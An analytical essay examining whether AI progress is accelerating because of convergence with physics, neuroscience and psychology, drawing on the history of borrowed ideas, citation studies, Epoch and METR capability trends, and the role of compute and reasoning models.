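John Hopfield, a physicist, based his 1982 network on the theory of disordered magnets called spin glasses. Each unit points up or down, like a tiny magnet, and each connection pulls two units towards agreeing or disagreeing. The network's energy is low when most of these pulls are satisfied, and units flip one at a time, only when that lowers the energy. If the connections give stored patterns low energy, a network that starts from a damaged pattern tends to settle into the intact one.

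Hinton, Terrence Sejnowski and David Ackley made the units' flips random in their Boltzmann machine of 1985. The probability of each state is proportional to *e*<sup>−*E*/*T*</sup>, where *E* is its energy and *T* is a temperature, a formula from Ludwig Boltzmann's work on gases. For example, if two units have energy −1 when they agree and +1 when they don't, they agree 88% of the time at temperature 1 and 98% at temperature 0.5. Training changes the connections until the states the network visits resemble the examples it was given.

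It is hard to imagine the Boltzmann machine without statistical physics. In 2006 Hinton and colleagues used a simplified version to prepare a deep network one layer at a time, which helped revive interest in such networks. Within about six years researchers had more labelled data and better ways to begin training, and most dropped this step. Hardly any leading AI system today contains a Boltzmann machine. Hopfield and Hinton won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics.

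Diffusion models, which generate images, came from the study of systems not in equilibrium, such as a drop of ink spreading through water. In 2015 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues repeatedly mixed a little random noise into a picture until only noise was left. If noise replaces 1% of the picture's variance at each step, the original is down to about 0.7% of its amplitude after 1,000 steps. The researchers trained a network to undo each small step, and could then start from fresh noise and work back to a new picture.

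The early pictures were crude, but Jonathan Ho and colleagues produced realistic ones in 2020, and the first widely used picture generators of this kind followed in 2022. Yang Song and Stefano Ermon had reached almost the same method in 2019 from a technique in statistics. They also needed an equation that Paul Langevin wrote in 1908 for particles jostling in a liquid, so both routes to diffusion models relied on physics. Of the five borrowings, this one comes closest to being necessary for systems in use now.

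### Decades of delay

| Borrowing | Outside source | First version in AI | First strong result | Delay from source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial neurons | Model of the nerve cell, 1943 | Perceptron, 1958 | Zip-code reader, 1989 | 46 years |
| Convolution | Recordings from cats, 1959 | Neocognitron, 1980 | Zip-code reader, 1989 | 30 years |
| Temporal-difference learning | Rescorla and Wagner's theory, 1972 | Sutton and Barto's models, 1981 | Backgammon program, 1992 | 20 years |
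| Hopfield networks and Boltzmann machines | Spin-glass theory, 1975 | Hopfield's network, 1982 | Layer-by-layer training, 2006 | 31 years |
| Diffusion models | Jarzynski's work on systems out of equilibrium, 1997 | Sohl-Dickstein's model, 2015 | Realistic images, 2020 | 23 years |

These delays depend heavily on the choice of dates. Boltzmann published his formula in 1868, which would make the fourth delay 138 years. Most image researchers accepted neural networks only in 2012, which would make the first 69 years. But whichever of these dates is used, each idea took decades to give AI a strong result. If new ideas took between 20 and 46 years, a neuroscience discovery made in 2026 would first do so between 2046 and 2072. Someone who expects AGI within ten years therefore can't count on much help from current neuroscience discoveries, unless the delay has become much shorter.

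Ideas borrowed from other sciences may now turn into working AI faster, because much of the earlier delay was a wait for equipment. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) points out that many key concepts of deep learning date from the 1950s and 1980s, but researchers could not use them at scale until they had the hardware, software and data of the 2010s. The diffusion model arrived when all three existed and went from a first version to realistic images in five years, whereas the artificial neuron took 31 years to get from the perceptron to the zip-code reader.

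### Advances that came from engineering

The graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that does many simple calculations at once, ended the wait for hardware. Chip makers developed it for video games, independently of AI, as Klinger and colleagues note. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton used two gaming cards to train the network that won over image researchers. AI needed GPUs more than it needed most of the ideas in the table, but they came from an entertainment industry and didn't require any science to converge with AI.

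The transformer, the design behind current language models, came from a team working mostly at Google in 2017. Earlier translation networks had to finish processing one word before starting the next. A transformer compares every word with every other at the same time. A passage of 1,000 words needs a million comparisons, which suits a GPU because it can do many calculations at once.

Engineers call this mechanism "attention", a word from psychology, and *The Computational Lens* lists attention among the cognitive processes that have informed new AI designs. The likeness is loose, because human attention picks out a few things and neglects the rest, while a transformer compares all parts of its input with one another. Researchers introduced the mechanism in 2014 to fix a fault in translation networks, which squeezed each sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers and lost the details of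 long sentences. Psychology may have suggested the name, but engineers trying to fix that fault would have arrived at the mechanism anyway.

Large-scale pretraining means training a network to predict the next word in a huge body of text before using it for any particular task. It has a precedent in information theory, whose founder, Claude Shannon, measured in 1951 how well people could guess the next letter of a passage. Developers still score their models with a measure that comes from his theory. They needed that mathematics, but it had been available for seventy years by 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3 could do many tasks from a few examples. The recent change was an increase in the amount of text and computing power.

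### The bitter lesson

These engineering successes are consistent with an argument against premise 2. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concludes from seventy years of AI research that general methods which use more computation beat methods that build in human knowledge. He writes that "the only thing that matters in the long run is the leveraging of computation". Built-in knowledge helps in the short run, he argues, but progress then levels off, and the knowledge can make a system harder to scale up.

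Rich Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" gives four main cases in which general methods that used more computation beat methods built on human knowledge. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go followed the same course twenty years later. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical models beat systems that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In vision, researchers stopped designing edge and shape detectors by hand once deep networks could learn their own. Anyone who thinks linguistics and psychology will speed up AI has to explain why AI researchers discarded so much of what those fields offered.

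One reply is that the winning methods were often borrowed too. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that scale. In his account of Go, it was important that programs learned through self-play how good a position is. Temporal-difference learning does this, and Sutton himself had developed it from animal psychology. The best Go programs before deep learning searched by random sampling, a technique that physicists and mathematicians at Los Alamos worked out in the 1940s. Sutton also grants that deep networks for vision still use convolution. In *We are Who We Cite*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023) report that researchers trained in electrical engineering drove the shift to statistical methods in language research in the 1980s.

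The reply works, but it defends only part of the convergence argument. AI has mostly discarded what other fields know about particular subjects, such as how vowels sound or where verbs go in a sentence, but has kept the ways of learning it borrowed from them. Sutton does not object to these, since he wants researchers to build in methods that can discover such knowledge. But the neighbouring sciences have far more subject knowledge to offer than ways of learning, and even a borrowed way of learning usually wasn't very useful until computation became cheaper.

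Sutton chose the four fields he uses as evidence, so we can't infer from them how often built-in knowledge works better. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, compares related proteins from different species and has some molecular geometry built into its network. It made its breakthrough in 2020, the year after Sutton's essay.

### Whom AI researchers cite

Case histories tend to favour borrowed ideas that worked, while bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, also covers ordinary papers. *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tracks AI's references to other fields from 1950 onwards. Early AI researchers drew strongly on philosophy, geography and art, while modern ones mostly cite mathematics and computer science. Co-author Iyad Rahwan's summary of the study, *evolution of AI*,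 also mentions a "diminishing reliance on psychology and cognitive science". According to *After 1990 AI stopped citing work in psychology* (2024), a blog post that reproduces one of the study's charts, references to psychology peaked in the mid-1960s and fell until 1990. The post's title overstates this decline by calling it a stop. A reader of the post compared AI to aviation, where engineers presumably cited less ornithology after the Wright brothers had flown.

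The most detailed figures are for natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with human language. Wahle and colleagues studied some 77,000 papers and 3.1 million references, and found that the share of references in NLP papers that were to computer science rose from about 54% in 1990 to 83% in 2020. Over the whole period, only 7.6% of references went to linguistics and 2.6% to psychology.

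The study's single measure of diversity is the chance that two references picked at random belong to different fields, calculated as 1 − Σ*p*<sup>2</sup>, where *p* is each field's share of the references. It fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022, the lowest value on record. Computer science's 83% share explains nearly all of that low value, because 1 − 0.83<sup>2</sup> is already 0.31. Most other fields in the study did not become narrower in this way.

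By these figures, AI has been moving away from the sciences of mind and language, and premise 1 looks false for the fields people most often have in mind. The main exception is mathematics, whose share of NLP's references outside computer science has grown steeply. Psychology's share has also risen, while linguistics' share fell from 60.3% in 2000 to 26.9% in 2020.

But a growing field can borrow more from other sciences in total even as the share of its citations that go to them falls. Suppose NLP papers made 10,000 references in 1990 and 200,000 in 2020. References to work outside computer science would have risen from 4,600 to 34,000, even though their share fell from 46% to 17%.

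A reference also records only the last step in an idea's path from another science to AI. Someone who builds a diffusion model for text today will cite Ho's 2020 paper, which counts as computer science, and leave out the thermodynamics behind it. This gets worse as researchers cite more recent work, because an idea that took thirty years to become useful will hardly appear in their references. Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024) examined about 240 million papers from 20 fields and found that many fields now cite less old work than they used to. The decline was strongest in NLP, where the age of cited work fell by 12.8%, and in machine learning, where it fell by 5.5%.

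### How much outside reading a field needs

*Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi et al., 2013) gives a reason not to assume from the 83% figure that NLP researchers read too narrowly to have new ideas. The study listed every pair of journals cited together in each of 17.9 million papers from all sciences, and compared how common each pair was with what chance would produce. A paper counted as conventional if its typical pair was more common than the typical pair in half of all papers. It counted as having some novelty if the most unusual tenth of its pairs occurred less often than expected by chance.

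Of the papers that were conventional but had some novelty, 9.11% were "hits", meaning they were among the 5% most cited after eight years. The rate was 5.82% for papers that were only conventional, 5.33% for those that were only novel, and 2.05% for those that were neither.

On this evidence, papers are cited most when they draw mostly on familiar work and include a few unusual references. A field where four-fifths of references on average go to familiar work could have this mix in each paper, or it could have many papers with no outside references and a few with only outside references. The result is also a correlation, and citations measure attention, so it can't show that citing a neuroscience paper would improve an AI paper.

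Benjamin Jones, whose patent data showed inventors working in ever larger teams, co-wrote the study, which found some novelty in 49.7% of papers by three or more people and 36.1% of papers by one person. This suggests that scientists can partly overcome the burden of knowledge by working with others, though the figures don't measure the time that extra meetings take.

### Convergence inside AI

Many people who work in AI have seen a real convergence of another kind, among branches of their own field. Researchers once used different designs for text, images and speech, and now use transformers for all three. An improvement made for text can therefore help with images within months. This can speed up research, but it brings in nothing from biology or physics.

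The branches still cite one another little. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) examined citations among NLP, machine learning and computer vision from 2015 to 2024. Each community cited itself 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as it would if authors chose papers at random, and cited each of the others less often than chance. Citations from vision to machine learning came closest to chance. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) puts the same link at 1.1 times chance and finds no other above it.

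The two studies disagree about the trend. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons* finds that most subfields cite themselves less over time and describes them as increasingly open, while *How Does Research Evolve?* describes them as silos. They may both be right, because a subfield can become more open and still cite itself more than twice as often as chance would predict. Both results are also consistent with the spread of the transformer, because a thousand vision papers can adopt the design and each cite only one paper about it.

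Klinger and colleagues measured the variety of topics that AI researchers study. They drew AI papers from 1.84 million articles posted to a public server up to August 2020 and sorted them by topic. On two of their three kinds of measure, variety rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017. The third, which Weitzman devised for biological species, rose earlier and more smoothly. Private companies studied a narrower range of topics than other institutions, as did some of the most prestigious American universities. The evidence that variety levelled off is clearer than the evidence that it fell. Klinger and colleagues worry that less variety leaves AI with fewer ideas of its own to combine, a concern that also follows from recombination models.

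### Other sciences taking up AI

Newspaper stories about AI and science usually concern what other sciences take from AI, such as biologists using it to study proteins. The largest study of this is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024). They used a language model to identify the papers that apply AI among 41.3 million in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The share of such papers grew about 11-fold in geology and 52-fold in biology between 1980 and 2025, but they make up only 0.75% of the whole collection.

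Scientists who use AI publish 3.02 times as many papers as those who don't and receive 4.84 times as many citations. But when Hao and colleagues compared equal batches of papers, those that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics, and the scientists who followed them up engaged with one another 22% less. AI users concentrate on topics where data are plentiful. The 4.63% is the difference between AI papers and other papers. AI papers make up less than 1% of the total, so their effect on science as a whole must be far smaller, although the abstract describes the result as AI shrinking the range of topics that science studies.

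The study deliberately leaves out computer science and mathematics, so it isn't evidence about whether AI researchers draw on other fields. Figures like these show AI helping other sciences, at least in the number of papers, but premise 2 is true only if other sciences help AI. People still often cite such figures as evidence that the sciences are converging on AI.

*When AI Meets Science* (2026) gives little evidence that AI brings the other sciences closer to each other, which would make it easier for ideas to travel between them. In most fields, papers that use AI are over 40 percentage points more likely than other papers to cite computer science. But they cite other outside fields about as often as papers without AI do, except in a few medical specialties.

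AI-related articles in neuroscience spread less widely across the field than other articles do, according to *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience* (2025). *Quantifying the Benefit of Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Research* (2023) found that papers mentioning AI get a larger share of their citations from outside their own field, but notes that this is only a correlation. Those outside citations may come from computer scientists, in which case the two findings are compatible. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) describes the net effect on scientific creativity as theoretically ambiguous, because AI may make it easier to search close to what a scientist already knows and harder to search far from it.

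AI now seems most likely to have a two-way exchange with neuroscience. A researcher writing in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) reports that language models represent sentences in ways that resemble activity in the brain's language areas. She proposes damaging parts of a model and comparing its mistakes with those of patients who have lost language after brain injury. She expects a "virtuous cycle" between the two fields, but these experiments would mainly help neuroscientists and doctors. To speed up AI as well, findings about the brain would have to change how engineers build models.

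## Whether AI progress is speeding up

Premise 3 is that AI progress is accelerating. Whether the measurements support this depends heavily on the scale, because steady progress can look like an acceleration on one scale and a slowdown on another.

In the invented example below, the best model gains 10 points a year on an index. Each 5-point gain doubles the length of the tasks it completes on half its attempts, measured by how long they take a person. The last column gives its score on a benchmark of tasks that each take a person 16 minutes.

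| Year | Index | Task length | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 minute | 6% |
| 1 | 110 | 4 minutes | 20% |
| 2 | 120 | 16 minutes | 50% |
| 3 | 130 | 64 minutes | 80% |
| 4 | 140 | 256 minutes | 94% |

The index gains 10 points every year, and the task length quadruples every year. Measured in minutes, however, the task length grows by 3 in the first year and 192 in the fourth, so progress looks like it is accelerating sharply. The benchmark score rises by 14, 30, 30 and 14 percentage points over the four years, which makes progress seem to have sped up and then slowed.

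Acceleration would be an increase in slope on one stated scale. If the index had gained 15 points in the third year, task length would have grown eightfold that year instead of fourfold, which would be acceleration on both the index and a logarithmic scale of task length. The rate of 5 points per doubling is realistic. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam gives it as a rule of thumb linking two real measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the task lengths published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

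An index has no natural unit, though. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the ECI to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. "Twice as fast" on the ECI describes movement on that index, and a different but equally reasonable index might give another ratio.

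### The break in 2024

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, built the ECI because single benchmarks don't last long enough to show a trend. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the index drew on nearly 40 benchmarks at its launch. The method, which Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* describes as stitching benchmarks together, assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

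expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*a*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch's software searches for the values that best fit all the known scores at once. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if a third model has scores on both of their benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the AI company Anthropic released in June 2024, is at 130 on this scale, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is at 150.

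Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tests whether the slope of this index changed. The analysis covers 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, but only the 17 that set a record count towards the trend. Epoch fitted two straight lines that meet at a break, tried 5,000 dates for the break, and chose 8 April 2024, which gave the smallest errors. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before the break and 15.5 points a year after it, which Epoch rounds to a 90% acceleration.

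Epoch's 90% interval for the speed-up is wide, from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the break could lie anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024. When Epoch randomly resampled the data 2,000 times, two trend lines fit better than one in 80% to 90% of the samples, depending on how heavily the test penalised the extra line. Epoch did not compare the two-line fit with a curve that steepens gradually.

Epoch's table of scores also shows an uneven pace before the break. The record rose from 109 in December 2021 to 125.8 when GPT-4 came out in March 2023, or about 13 points a year. Over the next 13 months it gained only 1.5 points. The slow "before" line therefore averages a fast period and a nearly flat one, and some of the acceleration in April 2024 was a recovery from the flat one. (The early scores are rough. The one for December 2021 has an interval from 89 to 116.)

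Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) later provided a better test of the shape of progress. It fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date, to earlier data on four measures of capability, then checked how well each curve predicted the following six months. On three of the measures, the ECI, METR's task lengths and an index of mathematics benchmarks, the best fit was a separate straight line for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. These models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other curves did nearly as well, so the test supports an acceleration but doesn't establish its size.

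The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its results best. The test gives a model five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools. Epoch had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration. But the three measures that did accelerate consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers have concentrated their training. Epoch warns that progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

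That overlap also makes the agreement between the measures less convincing. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that the ECI and METR's task lengths may both show a break in 2024 because of a shared measurement flaw, since people design benchmarks around what current models can nearly do. Epoch keeps adding tests to the index. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced seven in a single update. If new tests come mainly from the areas where models are improving fastest, the index will rise faster than capability in general.

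### Whether the pace has risen again

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. It scored 174 on the ECI, up from the previous record of 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the score is higher than the trend for reasoning models before Astra would predict, but they caution that it is "just one data point".

The record was 154 in November 2025, so it rose 20 points in about a year, compared with 15.5 on Epoch's fitted line. The extra points equal about four months of progress at the fitted rate. However, the record also rose 19.5 points between April 2024 and April 2025, then rose more slowly for the rest of 2025, so a similar rise has happened before without a lasting increase in pace. Bogaart and colleagues also describe a change in how Epoch calculates the scores, but it moved the stronger models' scores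 by only about one point on average.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi accepts that public models alone can be read as showing a single jump, at Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and an unchanged rate of progress otherwise. He thinks unreleased models rule this reading out. METR's study of Anthropic's internal data did find that progress there has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On public models alone, a second acceleration is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than for the one in 2024.

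### How fast task lengths double

METR's measure has the advantage of a familiar unit, the time a task takes a person. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on software and research tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. They then fitted a curve to each model's success rate against task length. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, so it succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person 50 minutes, however long the model itself took.

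Kwa and colleagues found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the pace. The table shows the doubling times from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and the yearly growth that the newer estimates imply.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
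|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

All three rows describe the same history, but they lead to very different forecasts. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes on the new tasks. A working month of 167 hours is almost exactly five doublings longer. A model would reach that horizon in July 2028 at 196 days per doubling, in September 2027 at 131 days, and in February 2027 at 89 days.

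The doubling times get shorter as the window narrows, as they would if progress were accelerating. Because the windows overlap, the contrast between recent and earlier progress is larger than the table shows. But a short window contains few models, and the slope fitted to them depends heavily on the first and last. METR gives a range of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, but no range for the one since 2024.

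The choice of tasks matters almost as much. Switching to the new set cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, although most of the models were the same. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which steepened the trend line. METR considers the new set better but says it measures a slightly different trend.

Analysts don't agree on when the pace changed, either. Epoch dates a 40% acceleration in METR's measure to October 2024, while *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the break in February or March of that year. OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, so the earlier date would mean the faster trend began without reasoning models.

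Another LessWrong post, *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, accepts the faster pace but predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027. It argues that developers have been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed, and that they can't keep increasing it this quickly once it takes up a large share of their computing budget.

### Where the measurements run out

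METR can estimate a model's time horizon well only if the model fails many of the tasks. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 failed so few that its estimate of 12 hours came with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, which is nearly four doublings, or about eleven months of progress at 89 days per doubling. Opus 4.6 could have been well ahead of the trend or well behind it, and Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might be a statistical artefact.

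The next record, set by an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, was higher but no easier to interpret. METR put it at "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so METR treats values above 16 hours as unreliable. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described the enlarged task set as nearly saturated.

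The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replies that the tasks run out only because METR asks for 50% success, and that they would still be hard enough if it required 80% or 95%. The stricter standard can also change the apparent pace of progress. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Opus 4.5 set a record of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success on METR's older tasks, but that its horizon at 80% was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models.

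METR published a new version with much longer tasks on 20 November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that leading models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, between the 89 and 131 days in the January table. The task set has changed again, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests neither another acceleration nor the slowdown predicted in the LessWrong post.

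METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in its January set that took eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. If those estimates are too high, and more so for longer tasks, progress will appear to speed up as models reach those tasks. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, also objects that the people METR timed were a very small and biased sample of its peers. This could distort the measured pace if those people were unusually slow at the long tasks, but not if they were equally slow at everything.

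### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks are much tidier than most jobs, because they have clear instructions and automatic scoring and don't involve other people. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how Kwa and colleagues rated the messiness of their longer tasks out of 16. The average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

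This is good evidence that the time horizon overstates what AI can do at work, but weaker evidence about the pace of progress. If messy work always had a horizon 30 times shorter than tidy work, it would lag by about five doublings, or 21 months at 131 days each, but its horizon would double just as often. The objection counts against premise 3 only if the gap is growing. Within the narrow range that Kwa and colleagues could test, the trend was similar for tidier and messier tasks.

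Two recent failures also show where AI stood in late 2026 but not how fast it was improving, because neither result includes an earlier measurement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new evaluations in METR's November update, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks* reports that the best agents failed more than a third of their attempts on ShellBench, a test of personal errands involving emails, calendars and receipts.

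Naam argues that the gap *is* growing, using figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI agents doing real research tasks inside the companies. He estimates that the agents can handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success, after allowing for impossible tasks and faulty tools, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on the ECI and METR's trend would be 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, who can take up to ten times as long as someone who knows the particular field. Naam also finds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR trend would predict.

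The same OpenAI data show more progress on longer tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October agents went from 23% to 46% success on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. By October they did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. The length of task they could complete at that modest success rate at least roughly doubled in seven months, about the pace METR measured for 2019 to 2025. Naam may still be right about reliability, because agents can complete more of the hard tasks while improving much less on the last fifth of the easy ones.

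We can't yet infer much about acceleration from either reading. The OpenAI record covers less than a year, so it has no data from before 2024 for comparison. Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents, and if they choose harder ones as agents improve, the success rate will understate progress. The average also hides large differences between tasks. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

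Economic effects are an even slower test because they can trail adoption by decades, as they did when American factories electrified. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) point out that developers also sometimes tune models to benchmarks in ways that don't carry over to real use. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* expresses doubt that a record time horizon will by itself persuade companies to let AI work unsupervised. Weak productivity figures in 2026 would be a reason to doubt that AI was already transforming the economy, but they would not show whether models began to improve faster in 2024.

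## What is driving the faster progress

AI progress on benchmarks sped up in 2024, and Anthropic's progress may have sped up again in late 2025. Premise 4 is that convergence is a main cause. To test it, we have to separate the causes of the speedup from the reasons progress was already fast.

A factor can explain an acceleration only if its own growth, or its effect, changed at about the time the pace did. Suppose a bakery buys one oven a year, and its daily output rises by 100 loaves each year until 2024, when the yearly rise becomes 200. The bakery couldn't have grown without ovens, but if it still buys one a year, ovens alone don't explain why its growth doubled. They would explain it if the bakery had started buying two a year. They would also be part of the explanation if each new oven had started baking twice as many loaves, though we would then want to know what had changed about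 the ovens.

A factor that passes this test may still not be the cause, since other things may have changed in the same months. The test also allows for delays, so an idea that AI researchers borrowed in 1981 could help explain an acceleration in 2024 if it started to have a large effect then.

### Computing power

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading models grew by a factor of four to five each year between 2010 and 2024. This growth explains much of AI's improvement. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) examined more than 200 test results from language models built between 2012 and 2023, and attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement to compute and the rest to better methods.

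However, compute had been growing this quickly for years before the pace of progress changed. It can explain the change only if developers began to add compute faster, or if each addition began to help more. The second has better evidence, because around 2024 developers found a new use for compute in the reinforcement learning stage of training. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it had increased the compute for this stage by another factor of ten for its o3 model.

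A developer can at first scale up reinforcement learning without using much more compute in total. Suppose it uses 100 units of compute to train a model on text and 1 unit on reinforcement learning. Raising the second figure to 10 increases the total only from 101 to 110. Another tenfold increase takes the total to 200, and the one after that takes it to 1,100, so further increases are soon limited by the developer's whole compute budget.

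### Better methods

Any contribution from ideas borrowed from other sciences would show up in algorithmic progress. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. Their estimate only covers the period up to 2023, before the acceleration, so it doesn't show whether methods improved faster afterwards.

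In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which methods mattered. They started from a figure, based on earlier work, that methods became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They then removed important innovations from small models one at a time and measured how much worse the models became. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and others they found in the literature accounted for less than another tenfold, so the total was less than a hundredfold.

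Comparing methods at different scales revealed much of the missing gain. The transformer's advantage over older networks that read text one word at a time grew as the models got bigger. Including this effect brought the explained gain to about 6,930 times, most of it from the switch to the transformer.

These results pose two problems for premise 4. Most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could trace came from the transformer, which was a product of engineering rather than another science. The gain also depended on scale, so some of what researchers record as better methods is the combined effect of a method and more computing power. An idea borrowed from another science might also have little effect in a small experiment and a large effect in a big model, but researchers would have to test it at both sizes to find out.

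### The new method in reasoning models

Reasoning models are the most likely cause of the 2024 acceleration. To build one, developers take a model already trained on text and give it problems whose answers a computer can check. The model writes out its reasoning at length for each problem, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published a clean demonstration in January 2025. It took a model trained on text and gave it only this further training, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. The model's success rate on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The starting model was the same throughout, so the gain can't have come from a larger model or more text.

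The timing fits less neatly. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, while Epoch's best estimate for the break in its index was April, with a range that ended in August. But Epoch fitted two trend lines that had to meet. If a new kind of model starts above the old trend and then improves faster, its line meets the old one at a date before the new models appeared. The April estimate is therefore compatible with a cause that arrived in September.

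Reasoning models are the strongest case for convergence, because they are trained with reinforcement learning, which came partly from research on conditioning in animals. Read literally, the test is met, since a borrowed idea had a much larger effect just when progress sped up.

DeepSeek's method shows why the effect changed. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and each attempt is compared with the group's average. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0, and two of eight attempts are correct. The average is 0.25, so the correct attempts score 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Training then makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight attempts fail, they all score exactly the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

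A model that solves a problem on 15.6% of its attempts will succeed at least once in a group of eight about 74% of the time. A much weaker model that succeeds once in a million attempts will do so in about one group in 125,000. Learning from reward was therefore almost useless for hard mathematics until models trained on text were good enough to succeed occasionally. They reached that level through larger budgets, more text and the transformer. AI researchers had known about learning from reward for decades, so they did not need to draw on psychology for it again in 2024.

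DeepSeek's method also draws less on animal research than temporal-difference learning does, because it replaces the learned prediction of future reward with the group's average. It keeps the principle that a learner should do more of whatever has been rewarded. The psychologist Edward Thorndike studied this principle in cats learning to escape from boxes, but an engineer could plausibly have thought of it without his research.

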